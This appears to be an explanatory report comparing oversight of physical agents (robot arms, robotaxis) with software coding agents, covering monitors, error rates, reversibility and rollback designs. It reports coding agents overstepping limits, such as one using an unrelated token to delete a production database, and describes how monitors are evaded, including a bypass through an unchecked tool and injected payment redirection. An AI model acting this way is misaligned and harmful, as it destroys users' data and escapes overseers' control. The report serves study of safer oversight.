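# How overseeing physical agents differs from overseeing software agents

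## How a running agent is overseen

An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on the results of earlier ones. A physical agent is one that moves matter directly, such as a robot arm, a humanoid robot or a driverless car. A software agent acts only through digital tools, such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a text interface for giving commands to a computer). Most software agents today run on a large language model.

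People oversee both physical and software agents while they run. They assign monitors, which are programs or people that watch the agent and can raise an alarm, and decide in advance what should happen when an alarm is raised. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, defines the practice as automated monitoring that tracks behavior as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and then either halts the agent or passes the matter to a human. The definition concerns agents that use digital tools, but as written it would also apply to a robot arm.

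### The loop

Physical and software agents run the same basic loop. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey whose examples range from software repositories to physical robots, divides it into five steps. The agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant memory, proposes an action, submits it for checking, and executes it if it passes. The action changes the environment, and the agent sees the change in its next observation. In Xu's notation, the model samples a candidate action ã from its policy π(· | o, m), given the observation o and the memory m. Verifiers then turn ã into the action â that the surrounding program executes. A monitor can review ã before the program executes â, or it can read the record that the loop produces.

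Oversight adds a few parts to this cycle. A monitor reads a signal, such as camera images, joint positions, or the text of a command. It turns the signal into a verdict, often by computing a score and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm triggers an intervention, which may be to block the action, stop the agent, correct it, hand control to a person, or reset and try again. Engineers call the resulting condition a safe state if the system does no further harm in it.

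Designers differ on where to put these parts. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue for a separate layer outside the agent that checks permissions, monitors execution, manages recovery and lets a human override the agent, so that engineers can inspect and change the rules without altering the model. Robotics has a similar, older method called runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when an untrusted one is about to cross a safety limit.

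### A robot arm, a driverless taxi and a coding agent

Some robot arms are driven by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the cloth" directly into movements. The model issues a short burst of movements, then processes new images before issuing more. *ReAP* (2026) attached a monitor to a VLA called π0.5 while it picked up cubes and folded cloth. The monitor combines a detector that recognizes failure in the images with a predictor that estimates the risk of failure given the action the arm is about to take. In one run the arm left a cube on the table after several attempts to grasp it, and in another the cloth slipped out of the right gripper. Both times, the predictor raised an alarm before the detector did.

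The response to an alarm is a separate choice. *RESCUE* (2026), a method for evaluating such monitors, considers three options: let the arm carry on, start a recovery movement, or stop and reset the task. The operator on site is in charge, and sets the task, clears up after a failure and can stop the arm. Qin and colleagues note that safety standards for industrial and service robots require an emergency stop and a means of human override.

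In a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, the signal is the stream of data from the car's sensors, and the first monitor is the driving software. No one watches each car continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff respond when the driving system sends a request. They can offer advice, such as a path around an obstacle, which the system can use or reject. The car may also stop if its software determines that stopping is safest, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). It may then resume by itself, or a roadside crew may have to retrieve it. The industry calls a safe state of this sort, such as being parked at the roadside, a "minimal risk condition".

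It is harder to name the person in charge of the taxi, because neither the passenger nor the remote assistant is driving. In its investigation of remote assistance, US Senator Markey's office describes the driving system as responsible for driving, while remote assistants supply approvals or clarifications. The assistant is therefore the nearest thing to a human overseer during the ride, with authority to answer questions.

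The third example is a coding agent with access to a shell. A developer types a request, and the model replies with a series of tool calls, each a discrete action for the surrounding program to carry out, such as reading a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor on one such agent. File reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions that could do damage go first to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks them.

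Oversight of a running software agent relies on text. In the design Anthropic describes, a classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway the verdict, and removes tool outputs because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control passes to the developer. If no developer is present, the program terminates the agent.

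In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic built the classifier to block a command like this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Blocking the command leaves the branches in place.

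### Checking before and checking after

The classifier in that example is a blocking monitor, which must approve an action before the program carries it out. An after-the-fact monitor reviews actions that have already happened. Anthropic uses both. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged and had a model grade each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Such a review can't prevent the harm it finds, but it can lead to a repair, a new rule or a better classifier. Qin and colleagues trace the distinction to earlier research on rules for groups of software agents, which separated "regimentation" (making a forbidden act impossible) from "sanctioning" (penalizing it later).

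Some monitors fall between the two, because an action can take time. A robot may start a movement that every check has approved, and then a person may step into its path. In 1,000 randomized trials in simulation, Qin and colleagues found that checks made before execution stopped 96.2% of unauthorized actions, and that rival systems with similar checks did equally well. But those rivals detected none of the violations that developed during an action, while a monitor that kept watching detected 61.3%. The exact figures call for some caution, because they come from a simulator and were reported by the designers of the system that did best. Whatever the exact figures, a check that finishes before an action starts can't detect what happens afterwards.

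Partnership on AI recommends layers of oversight before an action, during it, and across steps. Oversight across steps is meant to catch problems that only show up in a sequence, as when an agent reads a password in one step and sends a file to a stranger ten steps later.

### False alarms and misses

A monitor can go wrong in two ways. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions, or of successful runs, that it flags. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions, or of failing runs, that it lets through. Anthropic tested the coding agent's classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The published percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

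| Tool calls | Flagged | Let through | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 | False-alarm rate: 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4% |
| Harmful | 43 | 9 | 52 | Miss rate: 9 ÷ 52 = 17% |

Reducing false alarms tends to increase the share of dangerous calls missed. The quick first stage of Anthropic's classifier, tuned to err on the side of blocking, flags 8.5% of harmless calls, or about 850 of the 10,000. A slower second stage reasons through only the flagged calls and clears most of them. This reduces the false alarms to 40, but it also clears some dangerous calls, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

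With only 52 harmful cases, one extra miss changes the miss rate by about two percentage points. Anthropic reports a better miss rate of 11% in a later, larger test, where the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. But experimenters wrote and inserted those commands, while the 52 cases came from an agent that was trying to be helpful. Harmful actions by such an agent are probably harder to catch because they resemble something the user did ask for.

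The chance that an alarm is genuine depends on how common harmful actions are, as well as on these two rates. Suppose one tool call in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 would be harmful, and a monitor with the rates in the table would flag 83 of them, along with about 400 of the 99,900 harmless calls. Only about one alarm in six would be genuine, even though the monitor clears 99.6% of harmless calls.

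A false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per run. The 0.4% rate is per action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a paper on safety checks for tool-using agents, cites monitors that read the recorded trace of a whole run, catch most attacks, and raise false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. If false alarms occurred independently at 0.4% per action, a harmless run of 100 checked actions would have a 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one, or about 33%. The two monitors could therefore be about equally prone to false alarms.

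Monitoring of robot arms is usually evaluated per run, and the bad outcome is usually a failed task. A run that leaves a cube on the table counts as a failure even though it hurt nobody. The coding agent's classifier checks for damage or overreach, regardless of whether the code works. Miss rates from the two fields therefore cannot be compared directly.

### A difference of degree

The line between physical and software agents is less sharp than the three examples suggest. The monograph *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a physical agent as a goal-directed and fairly autonomous unit that perceives physical conditions, acts through its own body, and uses feedback from the physical effects to adjust what it does next. A digital agent may reason, plan and remember in the same way, so the monograph distinguishes the two by the state that an action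 changes directly. A digital agent edits a file or queries a database. Physical consequences may follow if another system passes them on, but the agent's "immediate action space is digital."

An agent's actions can be described by what they change directly and by what may eventually follow. A coding agent that sends a command to switch off a pump has a digital action space, but its action has a physical consequence. Whether it remains a software agent depends partly on feedback. The monograph counts a system as physical AI if it perceives a physical process, intervenes in it, and uses the result to guide its next move. Sending commands to controlled equipment counts as intervening. An agent that switches the pump only once does not meet this definition, but one that reads the water level every minute and keeps adjusting the pump arguably does, even though it has no body in the ordinary sense.

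Two of the monograph's examples fall in this middle ground. One is a traffic-management system that estimates conditions from detectors across a city and changes the timing of the lights. The other is a learned controller for the magnets that hold the plasma in the TCV tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. Both measure the physical world and act on it in response, through fixed installations. By contrast, a factory robot that repeats one programmed weld all day is a robot but barely an agent, because it makes so few choices of its own.

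A robot can also be a mixed case, when a language model plans its actions. In October 2026, the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported on a customer installation by the automation startup MicroFactory in *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付*, an article on how general-purpose models are changing robotics. MicroFactory's founder said that general-purpose language models worked out the control plan and dedicated programs carried it out. An overseer of such a system could review the plan as text, as with a coding agent, and watch the machine's movements, as with a robotic arm.

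### What is in use in late 2026

All three examples have counterparts in commercial service. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

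In August 2026, Anthropic made the blocking classifier the coding agent's default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, it announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps. Developers can still choose to approve each action themselves.

Robot arms driven by VLAs are at an earlier stage. The robotics company Nomagic has a VLA running in live warehouses and says it halved the number of times a person had to step in because of the robot, according to Constantin's *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (2026). Warehouse robots as a whole operate on a larger scale. Boston Dynamics says its Stretch machines have unloaded more than 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Most humanoid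 deployments are still only planned. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Much of the detailed evidence on monitoring VLAs therefore comes from research experiments, while Waymo and Anthropic can draw on systems that the public uses every day.

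## Three views of how far the two problems differ

Physical and software agents share a loop, but they may not be equally hard to oversee. Some researchers think physical agents are harder, because the physical world has no undo command and no isolated place to try things out. One could also argue that software agents are harder, because whether their actions do harm depends on what people meant and what they permitted. Other researchers see both as a single engineering problem, one that robotics and other safety-critical industries have worked on for decades.

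### Physical oversight is harder

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the fullest argument. It describes Thea, a program that applies the design of coding agents to robots. A language model controls the robot by calling tools, as a coding agent does, except that these tools do things like navigate a room or pick up a cup. Most of the coding agent's design carried over, but Wang and colleagues found that software gives an agent two things that the physical world doesn't.

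A code repository is text that stays where it is, so a coding agent can search all of it at any time. A robot receives a stream of images, each showing part of the scene at one moment, and has to piece together and remember the rest. A coding agent also gets an exit code after each command, a number that indicates whether the command ran without error. When a robot's gripper closes, no equivalent signal reports whether it is holding the cup, only the rim, or nothing.

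Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the decades programmers spent building file systems, error messages and test suites, which already existed when coding agents were developed. If they are right, some of the gap could close as engineers build equivalents for robots. Thea has two early equivalents, a running map of the objects around the robot and a second model that judges whether each action succeeded. Both are imperfect substitutes. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of retrying failed steps, the second model's accuracy limits how reliable the whole system can become.

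The gap in safety may be harder to close. Developers can run a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions cannot affect real systems. Robots, as Wang and colleagues put it, work in a world with "no sandbox and no undo", so a safety check has to come before the movement. Thea measures the distance to nearby obstacles just before the robot's base moves, and blocks or shortens the move if there isn't enough room. The language model cannot skip or override this check. Wang and colleagues also say that robots lack the permission rules that coding agents have, which seems too strong, since Thea's own check is such a rule. They leave force limits and safety around people for later work.

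Surveys of embodied AI (AI that acts through a body) add the problem of speed. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, argue that physical dynamics can amplify an error in perception or planning before anything corrects it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists strict latency budgets for defenses among the features that set robots apart from text agents. A latency budget is the longest time that detection, decision and intervention can take together and still prevent the harm.

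The surveys also argue that methods developed for text miss physical danger. According to Feng and colleagues, a text filter does not check that a movement stays within the limits of the hardware or the surroundings, and an instruction with no harmful words can lead to a hazardous action. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) stresses that robots act on uncertain sensing and incomplete knowledge. Its example is a slight disturbance to a camera's input that makes a driverless car misread a stop sign. The same mistake in a photo-labeling program would produce only a wrong label.

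Qin and colleagues compare the two fields most directly. They write that when a monitor blocks a message between software agents, the blocked action has "no physical residue". With a robot, joint positions and contact forces keep changing while the monitor decides, and people nearby keep moving. A dropped object or a collision calls for recovery procedures that have no direct counterpart in the older research on rules for software agents.

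*Open questions in physical AI safety*, an online essay, defends a more moderate version of this view. It argues that giving a model a body turns sandboxes, dry runs and rollbacks "from guarantees into estimates". A robot developer can still rehearse a task in a simulator, but has to estimate how closely the simulator matches the world. The essay also criticizes work on robot safety for concentrating on keeping robots from bumping into people, which it considers a solved problem, and leaving the model's decisions unguarded.

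This case is weakest in its picture of software. The comparison is usually with a coding agent that works on files it can restore, but many software agents also send emails and make payments. Exit codes are also limited, because they indicate only whether a command ran, not whether the user wanted it. In Anthropic's example of the agent that tried to delete old branches from a shared server, the deletion would have returned a success code if it had gone through.

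### Software oversight is harder

No one seems to have argued at length that software agents are harder to oversee than physical ones. Anyone making that argument has to piece it together from research on permissions and monitoring for language-model agents.

This view starts from the fact that the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on who authorized it. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on permissions for software agents, describes a task in which an agent must read a file and then make a payment. An attacker's message tells the agent to use a different account. The agent calls the payment tool as expected, and only the account has changed. A monitor can catch this only if it has information about which account the user meant. By contrast, a monitor that keeps a robot's gripper away from a person's hand needs to measure the distance between them, which is the same whoever gave the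 instruction.

*AIRGuard* (2026) proposes that in such cases, the documents and messages an agent reads may inform its actions, but only the user or a protected policy may authorize them. This rule is hard to apply. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested a monitor that reads the outside text behind an agent's action and judges whether the action is legitimate. When the outside text agreed with the user, the monitor flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and only 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the two conflicted, it flagged all 48 actions and so failed to distinguish authorized from unauthorized ones. This was a small test of one monitor, and others may not fail in the same way.

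Software agents also have more ways to act. Earlier agents chose from a predefined set of actions in an environment that engineers had modeled explicitly, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). A language-model agent picks tools by reading their descriptions, and several planning steps, retrieved documents and other agents may come between the user's request and the resulting action. Blocking one way of doing something may leave another open. *CAGE* (2026) cites a stress test of Anthropic's command classifier in which an agent could achieve the same effect through a tool the classifier did not check.

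*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) disputes that actions are the hard part. It argues that developers know an agent's action space when they build it, whereas the states of a complex environment are hard to define or observe. It therefore proposes to regulate agents by their sequences of actions. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a developer can know every tool an agent has and still be unable to foresee what the agent will do with them. A shell, for example, is a single tool, but it accepts any command.

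The last argument is that a software agent may understand its monitor. A language model can explain and justify what it does, so Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary from its classifier. This precaution does not show that agents try to deceive their monitors. Designers of robot-arm monitors have had less reason to take it, because a vision-language-action model that outputs only movements can't justify them.

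The argument applies to any agent that acts on language, not only software agents. A robot can move safely and still do something its operator never authorized, which *AuthGuard-R* (2026) calls "safety-compliant mission hijacking". Coding agents can now also control a robot arm directly, as *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes, so a single agent can raise both sets of problems. But the argument is strongest for software agents, because so few of their harmful actions can be recognized without knowing what someone intended.

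### One engineering problem

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, make the strongest case that the methods transfer. They think that safety work on language models is at a stage that robotics passed through decades ago, when the abilities of robots had outrun the tools for reasoning about them. They offer robotics as a "technical playbook", and begin with a description that fits both kinds of agent:

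sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the system at time t, aₜ is the action the agent takes, and ξₜ stands for everything that the agent does not control. The function f gives the next state. Engineers then specify a safe set S_safe, which contains all the acceptable states, and work out which actions are admissible in a given state s:

A_safe(s) = {a : f(s, a, ξ) ∈ S_safe for every ξ ∈ Ξ}

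An action is admissible if the next state will be safe whatever the surroundings do within the range of possibilities Ξ. A system stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a safe state, always has an admissible action available and takes only admissible actions. Ramnauth and colleagues use this to distinguish detecting a violation from preventing one. A classifier that scores an agent's output only detects violations, and preventing them requires a rule that stops the agent from taking any inadmissible action.

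These definitions don't require a physical system. For a robot arm, the state could consist of positions and speeds, and the safe set could include every state from which the arm can stop before it touches someone. For a program that talks to people, the state includes the conversation so far. Ramnauth and colleagues applied their framework to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools.

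The difficulty returns when someone has to define the safe set. In one illustration from Ramnauth and colleagues, a reply to a frustrated user must score at least 0.50 for empathy. The system rejects a reply that scores 0.21. It accepts one that scores 0.47 if the designers allow a tolerance of 0.05, but rejects it if they allow only 0.01. The arithmetic would be the same for the distance between a robot and a person. But that distance has a true value, even if a sensor measures it badly, whereas people may never agree on how empathetic a sentence is. The researchers acknowledge that they can't offer absolute guarantees, partly because social norms are hard to turn into rules.

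The requirement "for every ξ" causes another problem. Physics limits how far a person can move in a tenth of a second, so an engineer can bound what might happen around a robot arm. No similar limit applies to the text a web page may show a software agent. The equations still apply to software, but they may not provide the guarantee that made them valuable in robotics.

Others base the case on how engineers build a system. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues that reliability is "first and foremost" a property of a system's architecture. His running example is an agent that looks after the electric power systems of autonomous vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, the agent suggests a cause and tests its plan in a simulation. It may then reduce the vehicle's power, a reversible step. If any check fails, the agent takes no action and calls a person. Nowaczyk says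 the same design would suit a data center, an industrial robot or a clinic "with minor changes", such as different tools and adjusted policies. Those who think one field is harder would probably reply that writing the policies is most of the work.

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, makes a similar proposal for runtime verification, which checks a system against formal rules while it runs. Since no one can fully verify a language model's internals, he suggests that regulators might instead ask for monitoring of its behavior as part of the evidence already needed to certify cars and aircraft. He also concedes that physical oversight could be harder in some cases, because a monitor that has to consult a language model may be too slow for driving or medical robotics.

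Partnership on AI likewise treats safety-critical industries as a foundation for agent design. Its report ranks the need for monitoring by three factors: the stakes of an action, its reversibility, and what the agent's design lets it do, such as keep memories between sessions. The factors do not include whether the action is physical. The report classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, which suggests that software actions cannot always be undone.

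Even if the methods transfer, most of the work of applying them remains. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, say that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at the scale at which companies are deploying them. Srikumar is also an author of the Partnership on AI report. Another Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records that monitoring requires. This qualifies the claim by Wang and colleagues that software is readable without extra work, because although the agent can read its files, the overseer needs a record of what the agent did, and someone has to build the system that keeps it.

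Some researchers also doubt how well the older methods work on today's robots. Koopman's *Embodied AI Safety* uses robotaxi incidents to argue that familiar assumptions of safety engineering no longer hold once machine learning makes the decisions. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient for embodied AI. If methods developed for older machines don't fully cover newer ones, we can't assume they will transfer to software agents. But these doubts may also mean that the important distinction is between learned and hand-written controllers, which would put physical and software agents in the same category.

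### Where the views agree and where they part

All three views favor checks that are outside the model and run before the action. Examples are Thea's obstacle check and the separate observer that Ramnauth and colleagues place over a language model. *AuthGuard-R* similarly keeps authority outside the language model that plans the robot's actions. Ramnauth and colleagues also apply methods from robots to language models, and Wang and colleagues apply methods from coding agents to robots. The success of Thea's borrowed design is some evidence that overseeing physical and software agents is a single engineering problem, although its designers also give the strongest reasons to think physical oversight is harder.

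The three views disagree about how much information a check has, how quickly it must work and what happens when it is wrong. Claims about permanent harm and fast-moving errors bear on whether mistakes can be undone and how much time there is to catch them. The contrast between camera images and text bears on what an overseer can see, and the contrast between simulators and sandboxes bears on how well actions can be rehearsed. If a monitor can't distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones, it is unclear how useful its alarms are and what role the people who receive them can play. The most direct test of the view that the two problems are one is whether methods for overseeing one kind of agent also work for the other.

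The answers may favor different views. For example, robots could leave less time to intervene, while software agents could produce alarms that are less useful. The table shows what each view predicts. Proponents of these views state some of the predictions outright, but the entries on alarms and people, and most of those in the "Software is harder" column, are inferences from the arguments above.

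| Question | Physical is harder | Software is harder | One problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can harm be undone? | Usually in software, rarely in the physical world | Files can be restored, but payments and leaked data often can't be recalled | It depends on the action, in both fields |
| How much time is there? | Much less for robots | Extra time helps little if the monitor can't judge the action | Each system has its own latency budget |
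| What can the overseer see? | Software state is exact, robot sensing is partial | The action is visible, but its purpose and authority are not | Whatever designers build the system to record |
| Can failures be rehearsed? | Sandboxes are faithful, simulators only approximate | Tests miss many situations, and the agent may recognize a test | Yes, by simulating before acting in both fields |
| What is an alarm worth? | Little for a robot if it comes late | Little if permitted actions also set it off | It depends on error rates and the fallback |
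| What do people add? | Little in the last seconds before a collision | Knowledge of what was meant, if they can follow the agent's work | Approval, override and takeover in both fields |
| Do methods transfer? | Only after engineers rebuild what software provides | Only where someone can define what is safe | Yes, with different tools and rules |

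## Whether harm can be undone and whether stopping is safe

Any comparison of whether harm by physical and software agents can be undone has to start with individual actions. Wang and colleagues wrote that robots have "no sandbox and no undo", in contrast to coding agents, which often have both. But software agents also do things that nobody can undo, and a robot can reverse some of its mistakes by putting an object back where it was.

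### Three classes of reversibility

After a harmful action, people may be able to restore things exactly as they were. If they can't, they may be able to compensate by taking a further step that leads to a different but acceptable state. After some actions, they can do neither.

Planning research gives exact restoration a formal definition. As *POLAR* (2026) recounts, an action *a* is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that held before it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a single inverse action a⁻¹:

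exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

An action has an exact inverse if performing the action and then its inverse leaves the world as if nothing had happened, such as creating a file and then deleting it. Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable if it has no exact inverse but a later action, such as canceling a ticket for a fee, can make the result acceptable.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to write that state back. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They wrote these conditions for software, but the last one also makes sense for robots. A robot that leaves a chair in the wrong place can move it back, but if someone has already tripped over the chair, moving it doesn't undo the fall.

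| | Software agent | Physical agent |
|---|---|---|
| People can restore it exactly | An edit to a file under version control; a deletion that the host delays for 48 hours | A cup on the wrong shelf; a chair in the wrong place |
| People can only compensate | A ticket canceled for a fee; a rented server that is shut down but still has to be paid for | A broken plate; a dented car door |
| People can do neither | A leaked secret; a private message that a stranger has read; a payment to a thief who disappears; a deletion that also takes every backup | A death; a permanent injury; the loss of a unique object |

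Whether an action has been undone exactly always depends on what counts as part of the state. Waghmare and Sufi treat a code repository as restored even if its internal logs differ. By the same standard, a chair returned to its place is restored even though moving it used some electricity and scuffed the floor.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify some actions. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Both can be right, because a correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting but doesn't help if it contained a patient's medical records. Similarly, the owner of a leaked password can replace it to prevent further use, but can't take back what an intruder has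 already copied.

Waghmare and Sufi also have a class for actions that are hard to recover from because recovery needs a human, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort. Their scheme was designed for software agents, but by default it puts changes to physical state in this class, along with changes to access rights, rather than treating them as impossible to reverse.

### How software undo works

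Programmers most often use version control to undo changes. A program such as Git stores a snapshot of a project each time someone commits a change, and anyone with access can return to an earlier snapshot. Anthropic relies on version control when it lets its coding agent edit files in the project folder unchecked, since developers can review those edits later.

A snapshot can also cover a whole disk or a virtual machine. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), common file-system snapshots take 10 to 100 milliseconds to create and up to a second to restore, so an agent could take one before every risky command. But these snapshots don't save the memory of running programs, so after a rollback those programs may carry on as if the undone file edits were still there.

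A database transaction groups several changes so that they become permanent together when the program commits. Until then, a rollback can discard them all. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task. The agent changes a shadow copy of the files, while outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks the task as a whole and either releases everything or discards it.

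Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which an agent would do something harmful. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Versions of existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built both Cordon and the workflows, so Cordon may do less well on workflows that others write. The approach also has an inherent limit, because some messages can't be delayed. For example, an agent that asks a supplier for a price needs the answer before it can finish the task.

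When a process is too long to hold open as a single transaction, engineers use compensating actions. The usual design, called a saga, dates from 1987. Each step has a matching action that makes up for it, and if a later step fails, the program runs these actions in reverse order. *POLAR* describes two recent versions for language-model agents. SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, and STRATUS has an "Undo Agent" that keeps a stack of executed actions.

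Undoing an action usually requires preparation beforehand, because the action may destroy the information needed to undo it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore splits a tool into three parts. For a command that deletes a database, the "prepare" part saves the database's structure and rows, the "exec" part deletes it, and the "reverse" part can rebuild it from the saved copy. Sending external mail and making a payment have no reverse part, so CoAgent holds them back until the agents with priority have committed their work.

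*NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services return instructions for undoing each request, including any deadline for doing so. If one service calls several others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole chain.

### Where software undo ends

Restoring even a perfect backup can do damage if someone has worked on the data since it was made. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the later edit in all eight tests. A more careful method, which merged the versions, kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged, which protected the later work but did not undo the agent's edit.

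They found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the row. A test that compared only the database before and after would have counted this as a successful recovery.

A rollback also can't undo changes in systems that belong to someone else. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob. A service that Bob controls then makes the agent crash, and the agent's software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no memory of having paid, so it pays again. Banks guard against duplicate payments by rejecting a second request with the same reference number, but the restored agent generates a new number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment.

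In an experiment with a simulated bank, agents made a duplicate payment in all ten runs where they were restored to an earlier state, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. Restoring an agent can also let it reuse a one-time approval. In a related test, an agent was restored to the moment before it used an approval, then used it again for something else. This worked in both attempts when the server kept no record of used approvals, and failed when the server kept one.

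These limits matter more because few systems offer any rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over time, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to undo effects on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Railway hosted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Both companies have published accounts of a case from that month. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave its account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gave Railway's in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

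On Friday, April 24, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway one request, which took nine seconds and deleted the volume that held the live database. The backups of that volume appeared to be gone too.

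Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the offices reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

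Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all of its data back, and Tom's Hardware also described the recovery as apparently complete. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

Crane complains that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the creation process didn't make the right choice clear. They agree that the deletion request took effect immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, and after the incident Railway added the same delay to requests sent by programs.

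Few people could have known in advance that this deletion was reversible. Eleven days earlier, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer that the same request deleted a volume immediately and permanently. The safeguard that allowed the recovery also covered only the loss of a whole volume, so when a customer who had deleted data *inside* a database later asked for the same help, a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the cases "two very different scenarios".

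The deletion belongs in two classes. Railway could restore the data exactly, and PocketOS got it back. But no one could undo the disruption to the rental offices that Saturday, and the most anyone could do was compensate them for it.

Other incidents seem to have ended worse. In July 2026, the Russian outlet SecurityLab reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of it. An agent also reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

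### Stopping is an action too

If nobody can undo a harmful action, an overseer will want to stop the agent before it completes that action. This works only if stopping is itself safe and happens before the recoverability horizon, the last moment at which the available interventions are still likely enough to rescue the run.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that physical actions are not atomic, meaning they can be left partly done. A robot that stops halfway through a lift is still holding the load. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers approve an exit state for each action in advance, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission at random moments and checking whether it exits as planned.

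Machine builders have long had a vocabulary for this. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

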